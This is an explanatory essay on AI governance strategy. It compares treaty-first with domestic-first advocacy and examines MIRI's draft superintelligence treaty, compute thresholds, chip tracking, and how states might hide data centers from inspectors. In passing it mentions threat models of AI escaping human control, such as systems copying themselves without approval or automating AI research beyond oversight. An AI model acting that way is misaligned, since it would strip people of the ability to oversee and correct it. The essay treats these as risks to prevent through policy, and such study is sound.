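# Should AI safety advocacy aim first at an international treaty rather than national laws?

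## The choice, and the problem of competing countries

AI safety advocacy tries to persuade governments, companies and the public to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Most of it concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies build these systems, mainly in the United States and China. Much of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Many researchers doubt that anyone yet knows how to control such AI. Some campaigners want governments to regulate the companies more tightly, while others want development to slow down or stop.

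AI safety campaigners disagree about where to start. The treaty-first view is that they should first push governments to negotiate a binding international agreement. The domestic-first view is that they should first seek laws, company rules or export controls within single countries. (Export controls are national restrictions on selling sensitive goods abroad, here AI chips and the machines that make them.) Competition between countries is a problem for both views. A unilateral pause, in which one country halts frontier AI development whatever others do, might only give a rival the lead. But a treaty requires governments that want one, and campaigners mostly have to persuade governments one at a time.

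### What each instrument requires

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Governments negotiate and sign it, then each ratifies it by its own constitutional procedure. It doesn't bind states that never consent. In the United States, two thirds of the senators present must vote in favor, or 67 if all attend, so in practice a treaty needs support from both parties. Presidents can also make binding agreements with ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress, or on their own authority. A later president can easily drop an agreement made on a president's authority alone.

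A non-binding declaration requires much less, since governments only have to endorse a text. In September 2026, twenty-two countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, a US advocacy group, noted the declaration in *Statement* and urged the countries to go further. A government that ignores such a declaration suffers some damage to its reputation but breaks no law.

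A national law has to pass a legislature, which in the US takes majorities in both houses, usually 60 Senate votes to end debate, and the president's signature. The law then binds companies that operate in the country or want to sell there, but not a foreign laboratory that does neither.

An AI treaty would oblige governments to act, and they would use their own laws to make companies comply. A treaty therefore depends on national law for its effect, but a country can pass a law without a treaty. Campaigners who want national laws first rely heavily on this point. It does little to settle the question, because a national law may achieve little without a treaty.

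This dispute is about what to campaign for first, which often gets confused with what the final goal should be. Someone can think that only a global agreement would be enough and still spend the next two years working on a bill in one parliament. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone, has drafted a full treaty. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents that treaty as an "end goal" and includes a staged path toward it.

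### The race argument

The argument from competition is easiest to see with numbers. The following example is invented, and its numbers measure nothing real.

Two countries, A and B, each choose to race toward superintelligence or to pause. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. Each gets 5 if both race and 4 if both pause, since pausing forgoes some benefits. But if either country races, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get −100 instead. So when A races and B pauses, A gets 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −100 with probability *p*, an expected value of 10 − 110*p*. The other expected values are calculated the same way.

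| Country A's average result | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4 | −100*p* (−10 at *p* = 10%) |
| A races | 10 − 110*p* (−1 at *p* = 10%) | 5 − 105*p* (−5.5 at *p* = 10%) |

If B pauses, A does better to pause too when 4 > 10 − 110*p*, which holds once *p* exceeds about 5.5%. If B races, pausing gives A −100*p* and racing gives it 5 − 105*p*. Racing is then better for any *p* below 100%, because A faces the same risk either way and can win the prize only by racing.

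Above 5.5%, then, the game has two stable outcomes, both countries pausing and both racing, because in either case neither gains by changing course alone. Two racing countries keep racing because neither can be sure the other would pause, even though at *p* = 10% each expects −5.5 from racing and would get 4 if both paused. At that risk, A does better by pausing if it thinks B is at least about 47% likely to pause too. This threshold falls to 20% at 20% risk and rises to 89% at 6% risk. Convincing officials of the danger can therefore partly substitute for verification (the means by which parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it), and vice versa, since a government that believes the risk is higher needs less assurance that the other will pause.

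At lower values of *p*, between roughly 1% and 5.5%, both countries would still prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each would do better still by cheating on the pause, so a treaty would need penalties as well as inspections. Below about 1%, both would prefer racing together to pausing together, and in this example there is nothing to negotiate. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, which would fall in the hopeful range. But the outcome depends on what the countries' leaders believe, and a government that privately puts the chance at 2% has reason to sign a treaty and then break it.

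### Would a rival keep its speed?

The example also assumes that the danger is the same whether one country races or two, which could be wrong. If B makes much of its progress by copying A, a pause by A also slows B.

Critics of a unilateral pause argue that a country well ahead of its rivals can stop for a while when its systems become dangerous, and work on safety without falling behind. If it stops earlier, it uses up its lead when stopping does little good, and a rival will have caught up by the time the systems are dangerous.

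Defenders have three replies. The rival might pull so far ahead that it has more room to slow down than anyone had before. It might feel less hurried and pause too. Or it might turn out to have been a fast follower, training on the leader's methods and running smuggled chips, and slow down once there was nobody to follow. Defenders also ask whether Americans would think the world more dangerous if China had credibly stopped on its own. The critics find the first two replies possible but unlikely. They grant part of the third, but answer that the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it is least valuable.

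The invented numbers show how much copying would have to reduce the risk for the third reply to work. At *p* = 10%, a lone pause beats racing against a rival only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by nearly half, to below 5.5%. At *p* = 20%, it has to cut the risk to below 16%. The required drop is four to five percentage points in both cases, which copying is much less likely to achieve if the risk is modest than if it is high. People who disagree about unilateral pauses may therefore disagree mostly about *p*.

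Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both halted but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. The six-month figure comes from comparing the capabilities of existing models in late 2025, so it measures the gap at that time, not how fast the Chinese company would progress if US companies stopped. If followers depend heavily on the leader, six months is too low. But even a year would be short compared with the decades that Scher and colleagues think a halt might need.

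### What PauseAI asks for

PauseAI is a campaign group that began in 2023 and now has an organized presence in more than 15 countries. It puts a treaty first, but it has both called on countries to pause alone and doubted that they could keep such a pause going. In October 2024, PauseAI (2024) wrote that individual countries, above all the US, "can and should implement this measure right now", but that no country could be expected to hold a long pause while others kept training, so a global pause was needed. PauseAI (2025) kept both sentences the following February and added a demand for a new treaty process that is quick, includes the US and China, and gives no single country a veto. The last two requirements are hard to reconcile. Under international law, a country without a veto can still decline to sign, and a treaty that the US or China declined to sign would fail on PauseAI's own terms.

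By April 2026 PauseAI (2026) was proposing an international AI Safety Agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It also wanted the treaty's signatories to be able to block the deployment of a superhuman system, even a safe one, if a large enough coalition of them opposed it.

The newest statement, from mid-2026, opposes a unilateral pause more firmly. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe the group's demand as a binding international treaty, "never a unilateral pause". (Maxime Fournes is PauseAI's chief executive; PauseAI US is a separate organization.) They call the treaty an instrument and say they would back a better one if it appeared. They argue that a movement needs a single clear demand.

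Even so, most of their work is national. Da Rui and Fournes think that governments will agree only if voters at home push them to, and that one of those governments must be influential enough to convene the others. They report that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with them at a Brussels conference and asked for more public support. This is one politician's response, reported in a fundraising post, but it fairly illustrates how the treaty-first view works in practice, with advocates calling for a global agreement and lobbying whichever representatives will meet them.

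PauseAI also names a route that needs no treaty. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that if any one of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to. In December 2025, PauseAI (2025) therefore demanded that ASML and the Dutch government restrict supply to customers who bind themselves to a moratorium on superintelligence, submit to an independent inspector and require the same of their own business customers.

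This is a national measure with worldwide reach, so it doesn't fit neatly on either side of the dispute. It would also do less than the group's reasoning implies, because chips already in data centers would keep running, and a halt at ASML would limit chip production only as factories' machines wore out or factories tried to expand. A small country would also need a great deal of courage to cut off both superpowers at once.

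### The charge of unilateralism

Opponents often respond to a proposed treaty as if it would have the US stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander satirized this habit in *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (March 2026), a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual, monitored pause and an opponent keeps replying that China would win. The opponent ignores the better objections that the supporter suggests, such as that China might refuse, that it might sign and cheat, or that a pause would mean giving up real benefits.

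Alexander quotes David Krueger, the keynote speaker at a recent round of pause protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause first, then the US and China, followed by an international pause. A conditional pause is a promise to stop if the others stop, so neither side stops while its rival continues. In the example, this would move both countries from one stable outcome to the other without either passing through the cell worth −10. Krueger concentrates on America, believing that China has shown more interest in slowing down.

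"Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause", Alexander's supporter says. That accurately describes what the main groups now ask for. It fits PauseAI's wording from 2024 and 2025 less well, and some prominent pause advocates have argued that a US pause would be better than none, since rivals would lose the research they imitate. A more careful version of the charge, which Alexander's opponent never makes, is that campaigners could ask for a treaty and get a unilateral slowdown instead. This would happen if their pressure worked in Washington but failed in Beijing. A campaign therefore has to be judged partly by what would result if it only partly succeeded.

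Krueger's first step looked remote until the autumn of 2026. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that on September 12 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. A slower pace is not a conditional pause, and even a coordinated slowdown faced obstacles. Huamani and Chan (2026) listed them in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition.

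The same executive, Dario Amodei, gives the second step lukewarm support. On December 6 he wrote that the US industry should not pause unless China did too, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026). He put the chances of China joining at "very low" and added, "but we should try". A joint pause would give safety research at least an extra year or two. Amodei thinks a looser slowdown is more realistic, in which democracies constrain China through security measures and export controls while the Chinese Communist Party restrains AI at home because AI threatens its own rule. His opposition to a US-only pause is weak evidence against one, since Anthropic would lose heavily from it. His support for seeking China's agreement carries more weight because he expects the attempt to fail.

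### Two rival answers

Some strategists accept the race argument but draw other conclusions from it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the US should build a clear lead, guard it against theft and negotiate from that position. He expected that China would have reason to accept a deal once it could see that it was going to lose, and that the lead would let the US slow down at the most dangerous point. Scher and colleagues classify this plan as racing ahead while slowing opponents.

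The main objection concerns what happens before the deal. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Bauschard was criticizing Amodei, and the question applies equally to Aschenbrenner's plan. A government that expects to lose permanently has strong reasons to speed up its own AI development, steal its rival's technology or attack while it still can. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the US would still control an AI powerful enough to settle the contest. The plan works only if the leader slows down at the end, even with a rival close behind and pushing harder than before.

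The other answer is deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a standoff called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centers. Each state knows this and holds back. In the invented example, if the threat of sabotage reduced the payoff for winning alone from 10 to below 4, pausing would be the best reply to a pausing rival at any level of risk, even without a treaty.

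For that to work, a rival has to notice the bid in time and be able to stop it. Satellites can spot a giant data center but not a breakthrough in training methods, and a state can copy its models to other sites or put its machines underground. It is also unclear which step counts as a bid for dominance, so one government may attack over something the other considered routine. States could reduce that danger by agreeing on where the line is and letting each other check for violations, which would be the beginning of a treaty.

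### How the call for a treaty grew

The first large public demand was for a pause rather than a treaty. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, though at the time this would have stopped only the leading American developer. That September the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, hosted a week of essays for and against a pause. One critic, Nora Belrose, warned that a pause that wasn't universal would push research toward countries with looser rules. Her objection was hard to answer without explaining how other countries would come to join.

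Such accounts soon followed. The AI Treaty open letter appeared in the run-up to the first AI safety summit, in Britain that autumn. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft written with Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, proposed to ban the development of systems above a set limit of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* followed in March 2025 with a conditional treaty, under which countries would pause when their AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. (The condition there is a level of danger. In Krueger's sequence it is what the other side does.)

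The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. The scientists' signatures do not commit their governments, but they are evidence against the claim that nobody in China is concerned about AI safety.

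Two appeals in the autumn of 2025 drew much wider support. In September, Nobel laureates and former heads of state were among those who called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Unlike the red lines call, the statement didn't specify how to reach its goal, so treaty-first and domestic-first campaigners could both sign it without resolving their disagreement.

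Since then, advocates have mostly taken their demand for an agreement to national and regional politicians. In February 2026, PauseAI demonstrated outside the European Parliament to ask the EU to open treaty negotiations. Signatories of Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a 2026 petition led by popular video creators, call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The Center for AI Safety promised to deliver their names to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

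The Future of Life Institute works on both treaties and national laws. In September 2026 it cosponsored a forum in New York at which ministers called for negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. The same week, Aguirre welcomed the talk of coordination at the UN General Assembly and asked for more immediate action. Aguirre wants every country to immediately license AI systems before development and before release, make companies and their executives liable for serious harm, shut out firms that cannot meet basic safety requirements, and halt the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems. A government could adopt the first three measures without waiting for anyone else, and a large market that did so would have some influence over foreign companies too. The halt is harder because a country that adopted it alone would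 in effect be pausing unilaterally, giving up the capability its rivals most want to reach first.

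## How a treaty would work and be checked

If two rivals halt together, each needs to know exactly what the other has promised and whether it is keeping that promise. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles, which are meant to set out the promises and how to check them.

MIRI used to work mainly on alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In 2023 it adopted a new policy objective, an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, described the aim as convincing major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI turned to a treaty largely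 because it had lost faith in solving alignment in time, and it still says that the political will for a treaty is missing.

### The rules in MIRI's draft

An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers and propose changes to the limits, which either council member could veto. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) presented an earlier version that August, with an international agency doing the monitoring. The November draft relies more on the two countries' own inspectors and intelligence services, because each government will want to check for itself.

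The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are elementary calculations. Any training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and could use only methods on an approved list. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Developers could give existing models at most 10²³ FLOP of further training. These limits are strict, because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the legal maximum. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists three other proposals, which would ban training above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

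The draft would also control AI chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such cluster, though a timetable in an appendix allows until the second year for the smallest. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

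The halt would also limit research on methods that make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on ways of spreading training across many small sites. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

A country that suspected a secret site could request an inspection, and the host country would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. But the council would approve inspections by consensus, so as written the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modeled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the inspected country has no right to refuse.

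Enforcement has a similar gap, since the council also decides whether a country has broken the agreement. If a superpower blocked such a finding, the other parties would have to rely on Article XII, which allows any party with credible evidence to act against a project to build superintelligence. They could start with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, use cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. The parties promise not to treat proportionate action as aggression. Between the United States and China, the draft therefore ultimately depends on the same threat of sabotage as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, but it sets a clearer line and provides more information about who has crossed it.

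### Why the limits would weaken with time

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If training uses half of that, sixteen H100s perform 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. They reach 10²² FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, or about two weeks, and 10²⁴ in 125 million seconds, or about four years. Scher and colleagues give one week and two years because they assume a less precise number format that runs twice as fast. By either estimate, the owner of an unmonitored cluster this size could secretly complete a run large enough to need approval within weeks, but would need years to complete one large enough to be banned.

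Better algorithms reduce the time needed to train a model to a given capability on the same chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute required falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall 27-fold in three years, and sixteen H100s could then match the capability of today's 10²⁴ FLOP training run in about 54 days. After six years, a single H100 could do so in about a month.

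The draft restricts research as well as chips because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Without limits on research, inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers, which Scher and colleagues think may be impossible and would be wrong anyway. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold on its own.

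Delay weakens the limits in the same way and also lets chips spread. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months. At that pace, every nine months of delay roughly doubles the untracked computing power inspectors would have to find. Governments would also have more time to build secret sites before inspectors arrived.

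Another problem is that AI systems are starting to do AI research themselves. As long as humans do most of it, a treaty can ban large training runs and let people use existing models freely. Once existing models can do the research, inspectors also have to check what people use them for, which is much harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter. By June 2026, Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect (*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, 2026). When Scher and colleagues published the draft in conference proceedings that July, they still called it technically sufficient "if implemented today", a claim that was more plausible in 2025.

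### What inspectors could check

Tracking new AI chips looks feasible now because making them depends on a few companies, including TSMC, ASML and the only three firms that make high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, conclude that inspectors could follow every new chip and that governments could, in the worst case, halt production.

Inspectors can visit a declared site and count the chips, which is established practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a less invasive check that export authorities don't yet use but could build with existing technology. Trusted servers at known locations send a signal to a chip and time the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, but not what it is doing.

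Methods for proving what chips are doing need more development. Chips could report on their own work, but a government that owns them might tamper with them, and Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years. Inspectors could instead slow the connections between groups of chips. This would hamper training, which requires the groups to exchange large updates constantly, but not the running of finished models, which requires little exchange. It would fail if researchers learned to train well over slow connections, which is one reason the draft restricts that research. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared work and compare the results.

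*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a paper at a leading machine learning conference, addresses how a cluster's operator can prove it ran nothing undeclared. The method doesn't show whether the declared work was legal or whether the operator has other chips elsewhere. Until such tools mature, inspectors would need continuous access to the chips, or the chips would have to be off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a shutdown as a reliable fallback. It is technically reliable, but their analysis leaves out politics, and few governments would want to switch off data centers their economies use.

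Secret data centers are the weakest point in checking a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images. It found every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. This was a single test with few small sites, and intelligence agencies may do better. But small sites are physically harder to spot because they use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and supermarkets, while large sites need cooling towers, which are conspicuous on a small building. The table combines these results with the arithmetic above.

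| Size of secret site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for the same capability after three years of better algorithms | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 2 hours | Cooling towers |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 21 hours | Ordinary commercial cooling |
| 100 | 7.6 months | 9 days | None distinctive; fits in a 12-meter container |
| 16 | 4 years | 54 days | None distinctive |

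These descriptions are of sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected if someone tries to hide them.

Sales records would help locate the chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is, though, and Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers covers only 15% of the chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

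A thousand H100s running for a year at half their capacity would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and algorithms have improved a lot since. A secret site of this size, which satellites would probably miss, could therefore train a model better than GPT-4, though not one near today's frontier. A government could get further by continuing to train a copy of an existing frontier model. Inspectors would have a good chance of finding a project as large as the ones at today's leading companies, but they could easily miss one big enough to improve on existing models.

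Research bans are also hard to check. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, which found that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of them. MIRI's draft leaves clusters up to twice that size unmonitored. Scher lists 28 ways to check a research ban. Governments could quickly start rewarding whistleblowers, interviewing researchers and using ordinary intelligence methods, but automated checks on how chips are used need substantial work first.

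A research ban could be useful even if some people broke it. The people able to advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and most would obey the law. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, which is a large assumption, gains that now take three years would take thirty even at the 10% level. This argument fails once AI systems can do the research, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any people.

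### The staged path

MIRI's draft comes with a six-stage path, and most of the early work is national. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each country begins tracking its own chips and research. Next, the two governments open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. They then negotiate limits and test the checks together. The binding agreement comes only in the fourth stage. In the last two, the world works on the remaining safety problems and eventually builds superintelligence.

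Scher and colleagues call this path hypothetical and don't recommend it as such. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, presents it as one plausible way to a deal. The path starts with a joint declaration, so it isn't purely domestic. But a government could track its own chips without waiting for that declaration, and Scher and colleagues list chip tracking among the measures governments could begin today. Someone lobbying for MIRI's treaty in Washington could therefore spend years asking for national measures.

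A campaigner preparing for a treaty would still choose different measures from one with no treaty in mind. A register of chips does little by itself to make AI safer, but a treaty could hardly work without one. Checks on exported chips are useful with or without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* recommends them to enforce existing rules and to test methods that a later agreement would need.

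### A treaty that pauses only when necessary

The Existential Risk Observatory's Conditional AI Safety Treaty would let frontier development continue under supervision until AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, judged the risk unacceptable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that these institutes set a compute threshold. Developers above it would have to give public testers access to their models' inner workings during training. Cloud companies would report how much compute their customers used. The treaty would need both the United States and China to join.

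This is easier to accept than MIRI's draft because nobody has to stop until there is evidence of danger. It also builds on existing practice, since the British and American institutes had already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

But the treaty depends on judging whether a model poses an unacceptable risk, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests can't show that a model is safe, and that small changes in how testers phrase their questions can change the results. They also leave the burden of proof unclear. The institutes should "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, yet the duty to pause applies when they determine that it does. Most likely, the evidence would be too ambiguous for them to conclude either. An institute may also get deep access only to models developed in its own country, so Chinese officials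 would judge Chinese models and American officials would judge American ones.

Waiting for evidence also makes the pause harder to enforce. By the time the institutes call for one, a dangerous model may already exist, and governments would have to control its use as well as stop further training. Scher compares waiting to driving toward a cliff in fog. Governments that doubt the danger will still prefer the conditional treaty, and for now they include the two that matter most.

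### Three objections to MIRI's draft

One objection is that countries outside the agreement would carry on developing AI. MIRI replies that a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control nearly all production of advanced chips. It could refuse to sell chips or rent computing power to countries that stayed out, and offer both to those that joined. Chips wear out, so outsiders would fall further behind. This reply is strong for the first years, but it weakens if outsiders keep improving their algorithms, which MIRI concedes could eventually cancel the coalition's advantage. MIRI also cites the sanctions on North Korea as a model, though they didn't stop the country from building nuclear weapons.

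Another objection, which Scher raises, is that governments could use the surveillance for political repression. The draft would have them track researchers and monitor data centers, and Scher's list includes lie detectors, sting operations and monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because building a controllable superintelligence might give unrivaled power to as few as one to ten people. That is a reason to accept some surveillance if superintelligence is near, but it doesn't protect a dissident whose government misuses the system. Scher's suggestions do more to protect that person. Software would pass only suspicious cases to a human, and search warrants would need the approval of an international judge.

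The last objection, from people who also want AI development to slow down, is that the draft has no good exit plan. A halt could last decades, governments might abandon it, and the research ban would slow alignment work too. These critics would rather continue carefully and use AI systems that humans can still control to speed up safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early versions of these systems may be neither controllable nor able to solve the alignment problem. They suggest conditions for ending the halt, including years of demonstrated success in alignment research, broad agreement that the methods work, and a single development project under global monitoring. In the meantime, the technical body could permit exceptions for safety work.

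But the draft doesn't make these conditions binding. Ending the halt would require a consensus of the executive council, so either the United States or China could prolong it indefinitely. The other country could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

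## Starting with national laws and company rules

MIRI's staged path begins with steps that one government could take alone, and several campaigns focus on such steps. A superintelligence built elsewhere would be just as dangerous, so these campaigns have to explain how a law in one country makes everyone safer. They offer several explanations, some much better than others.

### Bans that require a government to negotiate

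ControlAI set out the fullest plan of this kind in *A Narrow Path* (2024). In the first phase, Safety, countries immediately pass laws and create institutions, including regulators that license frontier AI development, to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, countries create international institutions so that rivalry between them doesn't undo the controls. In the third, Flourishing, scientists learn to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

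No single country's laws can stop everyone from building superintelligence, so even the plan's first phase needs every country that could build it to adopt similar laws, which they are unlikely to do without an international agreement. The plan also relies on politically independent regulators, which China doesn't have. Local officials there often protect local industry. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, some of them under-reported emissions until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

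ControlAI has since drafted a law for Britain, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a national ban as "a first step toward an international agreement", and the bill would oblige the government to seek such an agreement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an American bill the same month. Sanders and Casar explain in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that its prison terms resemble those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

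| | UK bill | US bill |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | AI that could overcome the armed forces, government, intelligence services and police; work on automating AI research | AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity; any system with a listed "precursor" trait |
| Other limits | Developers must take precautions against improving skills such as hacking and manipulation | Advanced AI development pauses until a new federal department has rules in place |
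| Maximum penalties | Life in prison; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater | 20 years in prison; for companies, a "corporate death penalty" |
| International duty | The home secretary must seek a worldwide ban, hold ministerial meetings twice a year and report to Parliament annually | The government must pursue international agreements and use tools such as export controls |

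Both bills cover much more than superintelligence. Del Schlangen notes in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that one precursor trait is the capacity to automate AI research, which the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models have. The American bill would therefore ban systems that companies already use. Schlangen opposes the bill, but this reading looks right. The British draft also treats work intended to make AI materially better at hacking as a step toward superintelligence.

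Neither ban waits for other countries to adopt one, so the American bill would amount to a unilateral pause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes Casar saying that some people object to a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Casar also argues that no other industry can rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument for binding rules, but it doesn't address China. A clause delaying the pause until China adopted a matching one would address China and turn the bill into the conditional pause that Krueger wants. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but didn't endorse their ban.

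A British ban would risk less, because Google DeepMind is the only leading developer headquartered there. It would also achieve less, because the draft covers only activities in the UK and Google could move the work to California. The ban's main value would be diplomatic, but a reluctant minister could satisfy the draft's duty to negotiate with two meetings and a report each year. Sobel concedes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that the bill may not produce an agreement on its own. He hopes it will make the government face the problem and raise it when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

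Neither bill is likely to pass. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that bills from individual members very rarely become law. The British government said at once that a ban was not the "right approach", though Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. Sobel has proposed one such measure, a power to shut down data centers or AI systems in an emergency. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the ban, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for November 13.

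Employees of several leading AI companies endorsed the American bill, but it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) noted in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill will lapse when that Congress ends in early January. Reason reports that Casar now talks of a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement and might attract some Republicans. A bill like that would have a better chance of passing, and it addresses the development that would make a treaty hardest to check.

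### What ControlAI's lobbying has achieved

ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. Sixteen months later, 125 lawmakers had signed its statement. lgonza and a co-author compared the effort with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest and cheapest, since only about three full-time advisers worked on it. Both disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, that ControlAI staff helped to found the group, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

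Their own figures suggest that ControlAI did well for a new cause, but probably not better than every campaign before it. Of the 125 signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and the rest were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so fewer than 50 were MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year with three to five people. But it had a sympathetic press and 61% public support before it started, whereas ControlAI was raising a danger on which almost no legislator anywhere had taken a position.

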